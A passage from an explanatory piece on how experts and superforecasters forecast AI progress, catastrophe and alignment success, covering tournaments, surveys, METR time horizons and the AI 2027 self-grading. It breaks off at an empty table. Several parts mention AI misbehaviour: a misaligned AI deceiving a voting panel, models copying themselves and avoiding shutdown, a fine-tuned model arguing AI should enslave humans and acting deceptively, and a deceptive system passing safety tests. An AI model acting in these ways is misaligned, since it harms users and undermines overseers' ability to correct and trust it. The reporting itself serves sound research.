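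In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 80%, and the median date, assuming it happened, was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports this in a heading as a median forecast that such AI "will occur by 2050". But someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%, because the date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100.

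A vote on alignment success would need even more care, since misaligned AI could deceive the panel or leave nobody to vote. Suppose an expert gives success a 60% chance and expects the panel to recognise 95% of successes. The expert also thinks that 30% of failures would fool the panel into voting "success", and that another 25% of failures would kill the panel. The probability of a vote for success is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30%, or 69%. If the organisers void the question if the panel dies, the expert's best answer rises to 69/90, or 77%, although their probability of success is still 60%.

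## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, combining debate, accuracy prizes and reciprocal scoring. The organisers asked domain experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. They also wanted to know whether accurate short-term forecasters tend to agree about long-run risk, since that would help decide whose probabilities to trust.

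### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. Its full report lists 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Some summaries swap the totals, giving 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

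The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common among effective altruists.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They joined online teams, with experts and superforecasters kept apart, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
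3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. The merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and arguments, and everyone could revise a last time.

Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. Clancy counts 59 questions, while the institute's later accuracy study counts 172, presumably because many questions covered several dates. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts on questions due to resolve by 2024 or 2030, and for written arguments that persuaded others. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted both groups' answers.

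### The long-run forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians for AI come from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and those for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

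| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction was about eight times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether anyone would survive if it did. As with LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, neither event is the same as failed alignment.

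The two groups agreed much more closely where they had past data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Their forecasts diverged for events that had never happened, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds over months of debate, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking people to work on at least 15 questions each. He found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others said that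 people had lost energy by the time the expert and superforecaster teams met, and that starting in separate teams may have made each side more stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should give an unremarkable forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100.

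Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The best fifth of the AI experts at this task, about six of 32 people, gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all the AI experts. This would favour the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

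The best policy for a government can depend on whether it believes the experts or the superforecasters. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster scientific progress is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. The annual extinction risk Clancy derived from the experts' answers was 140 times higher than the risk derived from the superforecasters' answers. With the experts' figures, one version of the model implies that science should not be accelerated if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, but that threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures.

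### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

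| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI first winning Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

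We can measure how strongly these results favour the experts by treating each group as a single forecaster and dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters'. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. In the extreme case, where the four results count as only one, the odds are between 2 and 4 to 1.

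Both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI but not for climate technology.

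Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. This record does not justify using the rules to forecast alignment, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score very well every year until one happens.

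The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one member's opinion on questions of this kind. The medians may have been slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. These results don't help us choose between the two groups' medians for 2100, one of which is eight times the other.

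### Whether accurate forecasters were more worried

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So neither side can use these results to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The data are also too limited to show that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging long-run risk.

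One problem is that 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. Luck in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation we would expect between people's scores on two equally good sets of questions. Suppose it is 0.25. With 169 people, chance can easily move an observed correlation by 0.15 in either direction, so a result near zero is compatible with an expected correlation of 0.15. Correcting for reliability would make the true correlation 0.15/√0.25, or 0.30. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one like this, which would still be worth knowing about.

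The participants' skill also varied little, because the organisers had selected them for expertise or past accuracy. A correlation of 0.40 between skill and worry in a broad population would shrink to about 0.21 in a group whose skill varied half as much. The large gap between the participants and the public suggests that this selection mattered.

The scores also mixed subjects, so a participant who foresaw the progress in AI but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen could end up with an average score. Accuracy on AI questions should count for more in judging views on AI risk, but there were few of these questions and their answers were closely related.

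The result might have been the same even with many more questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction. If a worried person and an unworried one both give a test result a 40% chance, they get the same score whatever happens, so the question can't help show which of them is right about 2100.

Evidence from outside the tournament also shows no simple link between a forecasting record and low estimates. In summer 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similarly defined global catastrophe a 30% chance, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about such risks.

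### What the 2030 questions could add

More questions resolve in 2030, including several on which the groups did disagree. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% probability and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts' forecast will rise ninefold, whereas if he doesn't, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' forecast will rise by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

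Other questions cover spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and the software industry's share of the US economy. The institute can use these results to check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate people over the longer period hold different views on extinction. It plans to repeat the comparison for questions that resolve in 2050.

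But the arrival of general AI would not settle how dangerous it is. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI if general AI arrived by 2070. General AI meant cheap systems that could replace all human labour or transform the world as much. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts answered.

| Median probability of extinction from AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
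|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

Both groups gave higher estimates for 2100 when they assumed that general AI would arrive early. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5. The groups' estimates for 2200 were much closer, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how soon general AI would become deadly.

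### A longer debate among 22 people

After the tournament, some critics argued that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute responded in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found some of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

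Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each summarised the other's view. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

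| | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but little of this seems to have come from the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of one. The definition of existential catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves a large population alive, so that person had not necessarily become more optimistic about alignment.

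The two groups probably did not disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, the arguments it gave for the other side largely matched what that side had written. But listing someone's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, and some participants felt that the other group had misunderstood them.

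The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of long-run risk. They considered about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group less worried if it did not. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

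Part of the reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. The groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power, while the concerned group's were about alignment research and whether it was working.

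Their answers about the longer term do more to explain the disagreement:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

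Both groups expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

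The near agreement over 1,000 years is harder to interpret. The harms included extinction through accident, misuse or an AI's intention, the loss of half the population through misalignment, and a collapse in human well-being. People who estimate several outcomes separately can easily reach a high total, and nobody will check a forecast for the year 3023. But if the sceptics meant their 30%, their 0.12% for 2100 does not show confidence that alignment will succeed. Many sceptics called the risk worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

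For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would see such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out that people want to agree with their peers.

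## How forecasts by safety researchers have compared with outcomes

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and only 32 of them specialised in AI. Since then, people who work on AI risk, or worry about it, have made many more predictions that can be checked. Most are about AI systems' abilities, such as their test scores, and some are about AI's effects on the world, such as how much AI companies will earn. Very few are about alignment itself, and a good record of predicting test scores may be only weak evidence of good judgement about alignment.

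### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of the year. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, later compared their answers with the results. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common among safety researchers, but Epoch AI does not say how many of the respondents worked on safety.

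Respondents could also add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
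| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

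Two of the five median forecasts of test scores were almost exact, and the other three missed by 7 to 20 percentage points. The FrontierMath median was almost exact partly by luck, because earlier and later answers erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it.

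Of the tests, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because they misjudged what companies would do. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that did well might look like a dangerous hacking tool. Forecasting whether alignment will succeed also requires judging how developers will behave, since a sound method helps only if companies use it.

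The forecasters did worse on revenue, which they underestimated even though they were probably more excited and more worried about AI than almost anyone else. Many doubled or tripled the survey's figure, in line with past growth. That figure was out of date, and the three companies' real total at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents also overestimated how far their worry would spread. They expected over three times as many Americans to call technology the country's most important problem as actually did.

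The 80% ranges show the same contrast. Across the five tests, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly as many as should, compared with 65% for revenue and public opinion together. This is only weak evidence about calibration, because all the ranges for a question are scored against the same result, and there were only seven results.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group predicted higher test scores but was no more accurate. Its mean accuracy score was −0.01, against 0.06 for the others, on a scale where higher was better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). One reason may be that some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise quickly but don't think the tests measure what matters, so they can agree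 with pessimists about the scores while disagreeing about what will follow.

### Scoring three forecasts by hand

Four of the survey's questions dealt more directly with risk. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated the risk its models posed in several areas, from low to critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. Three of the questions resolved, all as yes, so readers can calculate Brier and logarithmic scores for the median forecasts on those three.

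| Did OpenAI's rating rise? | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |

A forecast of 50% on all three questions would have scored slightly better on both measures (0.25 and 0.69), but this does not show that the forecasters were bad at judging risk. If 60%, 30% and 65% had been the right probabilities, the expected Brier score would have been 0.226, and luck would typically have moved the average by about 0.08 in either direction. With those probabilities, all three questions would resolve yes 12% of the time if they were independent, and probably more often because one strong model can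 raise several ratings at once.

On the fourth question, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise. OpenAI unintentionally made this forecast impossible to score when it removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

Forecasts about weapons scored worst. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and it rose for that reason. The forecasters had focused on the harder of the two ways to raise it. Epoch AI also mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

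The autonomy question is about a rating of how capable a model is of things such as resisting shutdown and improving itself. These abilities make it sound like the question closest to alignment, but a forecaster could predict the rating perfectly without knowing whether the model would ever try to use them.

### How long a task AI can complete

Many recent forecasts use a measure called the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long skilled people take to finish each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to an AI agent's results that relates this time to the agent's chance of completing a task. The 80% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 80%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

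In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

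Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* extended METR's set of tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The article does not give the success rate, so the figure can't be compared directly with the LEAP forecasts. But if the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from its value in May, it would have passed eight hours in early October and would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' median. The experts' forecast for an eight-hour horizon would also be several years too late, because they gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028.

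LEAP's experts had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the earlier leading models had solved one each. Together, those earlier models had solved three different problems, so ability probably improved less than the scores did.

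Even very good forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, when the record for METR's 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

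Such wide intervals make the outcomes nearly as uncertain as the forecasts. METR warns that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes measured in May could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

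A larger dispute is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data OpenAI and Google had published on the work their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at roughly 9 minutes at Google and 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, at least 100 times longer. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no model could reach 80%. Until people agree on which measure to use, whether a forecast of three hours was far too low or far too high depends on the measure chosen.

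### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. It was written to include predictions that readers could check. In February 2026, two of its authors at the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025. They concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace.

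The scenario predicted that SWE-Bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each category of prediction equal weight, which produces a lower figure than averaging the 15 predictions individually. The individual average is a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less central. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the method before seeing the results. One prediction also existed in two versions, because the graph published with the scenario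 contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the underlying model implied, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Their forecasts of when AI would automate AI research had moved later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in programming had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

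In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had greatly underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

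One surprise can't prove the model wrong, and the size of this one is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 the model's forecast would have held up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Still, the surprise led the authors to move their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

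Outside graders have examined a similar work, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four have no grade yet, with two open and two too early to judge. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not do for theirs. Graders can still disagree about what "on track" means.

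### Predicting an alignment experiment

None of these results tests a belief about alignment. A better test is to ask researchers to predict the result of an alignment experiment before it is run. The best-known candidate is a 2025 experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training only on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and never warning the user. Afterwards, in unrelated conversations, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples had a harmless reason to want insecure code, such as a class on security.

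Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow harmful task can cause broader misalignment, and they call this surprising. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), AI safety experts who were asked about this in advance failed to predict it. Such a survey would provide evidence that is missing elsewhere, but the article gives neither the number of experts nor their probabilities. An expert who gave the result a 40% chance and one who gave it 1% both "failed to predict" it, yet their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.98. The survey therefore can't be scored from this account, and it should count for little until someone compares the individual answers with the result.

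The two versions of the experiment would test discrimination well. An expert who understood how the model generalises would give misalignment a high probability in the first version and a low one in the second. Whatever the results, an expert who said 50% both times would not have shown that understanding.

Famous surprises can also make experts look worse at forecasting than they are. Suppose experts give each of 100 possible experimental results a 10% chance, and ten occur. The experts are perfectly calibrated, but researchers are more likely to write papers about the ten surprises than about the other 90 experiments. Someone who read only the papers about surprises would conclude that the experts were wrong every time. A fair record has to include every result from a list of experiments fixed in advance.

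If the experts really were surprised, the result is a reason to lower the probability of alignment success somewhat, because it showed how easily training can go wrong. It was also evidence that nobody had a reliable theory of what training does to a model, and Betley and colleagues list predicting such misalignment as an open question. The lack of a reliable theory gives people reason to be less sure whether they put the probability of success at 95% or 5%.

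*AI 2027* also made a few predictions about alignment, which proved hard to grade. It predicted that by late 2025 AI companies would have no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely and Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents. But a footnote had limited the prediction to incidents that users had not prompted, and Grok's behaviour was partly prompted, so they left the question open. Another prediction, that developers would train models to follow a written specification, was correct, but they admit it was already true when they published it.

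### Targets and dates for alignment

Companies and researchers have also set dates for solving alignment. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, after both team leaders had left. The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed it.

OpenAI's announcement set a target of July 2027 for a solution but gave no probability of meeting it, so missing the date would not show that anyone at OpenAI misjudged the odds. A company can sensibly aim for something it gives a 20% chance if success would be valuable enough, and OpenAI said at the time that it might not succeed. It also said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community, but it did not specify how many of those researchers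 must agree.

Lifland and colleagues were more negative in November 2026, writing that companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace all their human researchers. They expect such a system in 2027, so evidence could arrive soon. However, they did not give a probability or say how to check the claim. The most obvious evidence of alignment would be good behaviour in tests, but a deceptive system would also behave well in them.

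The most carefully specified example is a forecast from 2020 by Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Shah forecast when most leading researchers working on artificial general intelligence would accept the safety community's concerns. He considered this important because companies will pay for safer methods only if the people they listen to think the danger is real. Ought, a research organisation, published the exact rules. Shah imagined interviewing 2,000 top AI researchers every year: the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. Among those whose work related to general AI, he would count the ones who met two conditions:

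- they broadly understood the main safety concerns
- they agreed that at least one unsolved problem had to be solved before anyone built superintelligence

Shah forecast the year in which the share would reach half. After half an hour's thought, he gave about a 35% chance that this would happen within 20 years, 30% that it would happen later but before 2100, and 35% that it would happen after 2100 or never. He gave only a 0.1% chance that it had already happened. Other people then sent him arguments, and several of them argued that most of these researchers might already agree. Shah raised the chance that it had already happened to 3%, and the chance of "after 2100 or never" to 40%.

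One commenter first estimated that seven of nine highly cited researchers would qualify, and guessed that a majority was likely within a couple of years. But the commenter had misread the rules and left everyone who did not understand the concerns out of the total. Correcting this lowered the estimate of the current share to about a third.

Shah gave a 40% probability to "after 2100 or never". Under his rules, that answer includes a world where superintelligence kills everyone before most researchers agree, and also one where it turns out to be perfectly benevolent and everyone realises there was nothing to worry about. Two people with opposite views about alignment could therefore give it the same probability, so Shah's 40% doesn't show that he was pessimistic.

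Nobody can score Shah's forecast yet, because the interviews that would resolve it were a thought experiment. The closest evidence comes from surveys with broader samples, in which more than half of AI researchers called alignment at least a very important problem, or favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold either view without thinking that superintelligence must wait for a solution to alignment. The surveys make an early majority for that position more plausible than Shah first thought, but they don't establish one.

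Ought paid a prize for accurately predicting Shah's revised forecast, not researchers' opinions. Ethan Perez won by staying close to Shah's original forecast and adjusting somewhat for the comments. The prize was a very small-scale example of intersubjective scoring, and Perez's win shows that he understood how Shah would react.

### What a good record on AI progress can change

The forecasts of AI progress can still affect someone's probability of alignment success, because they bear on how much time is left. Suppose an invented forecaster, Wanda, gives alignment a 50% chance of success if superhuman AI arrives before 2030 and an 80% chance if it arrives later. She starts with a 20% probability of an early arrival, so her overall probability of success is:

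0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 80% = 74%

After watching AI progress exceed her forecasts for two years, she raises the probability of an early arrival to 60%. Her probability of success falls to 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 80%, or 62%. Yusuf has made the same mistakes and changes his dates in the same way. But he thinks more time would not help, because the difficulty lies in how companies behave. He gives success a 70% probability whether AI arrives early or late, so his overall probability stays at 70%.

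Wanda and Yusuf have identical records on test scores, so we can't use those records to judge whether her 50% and 80% are better than his 70% and 70%. A government that wants to forecast next year's test scores has good reason to consult a crowd like the AI Digest's, though it should expect some large errors. It has no comparable evidence for trusting the same people's probabilities of catastrophe. To choose between Wanda and Yusuf, it would need to know how well each had predicted whether alignment methods keep working on more capable models, and whether companies delay a release when the methods fail.

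## How a researcher's role may shape the probability they state

A government that can't test Wanda's and Yusuf's judgement may consider who employs them instead. Suppose Wanda works on safety at an AI company and Yusuf is a university professor. Their jobs could be linked to the probabilities they state in five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Route | What happens | What we should see if it matters |
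|---|---|---|
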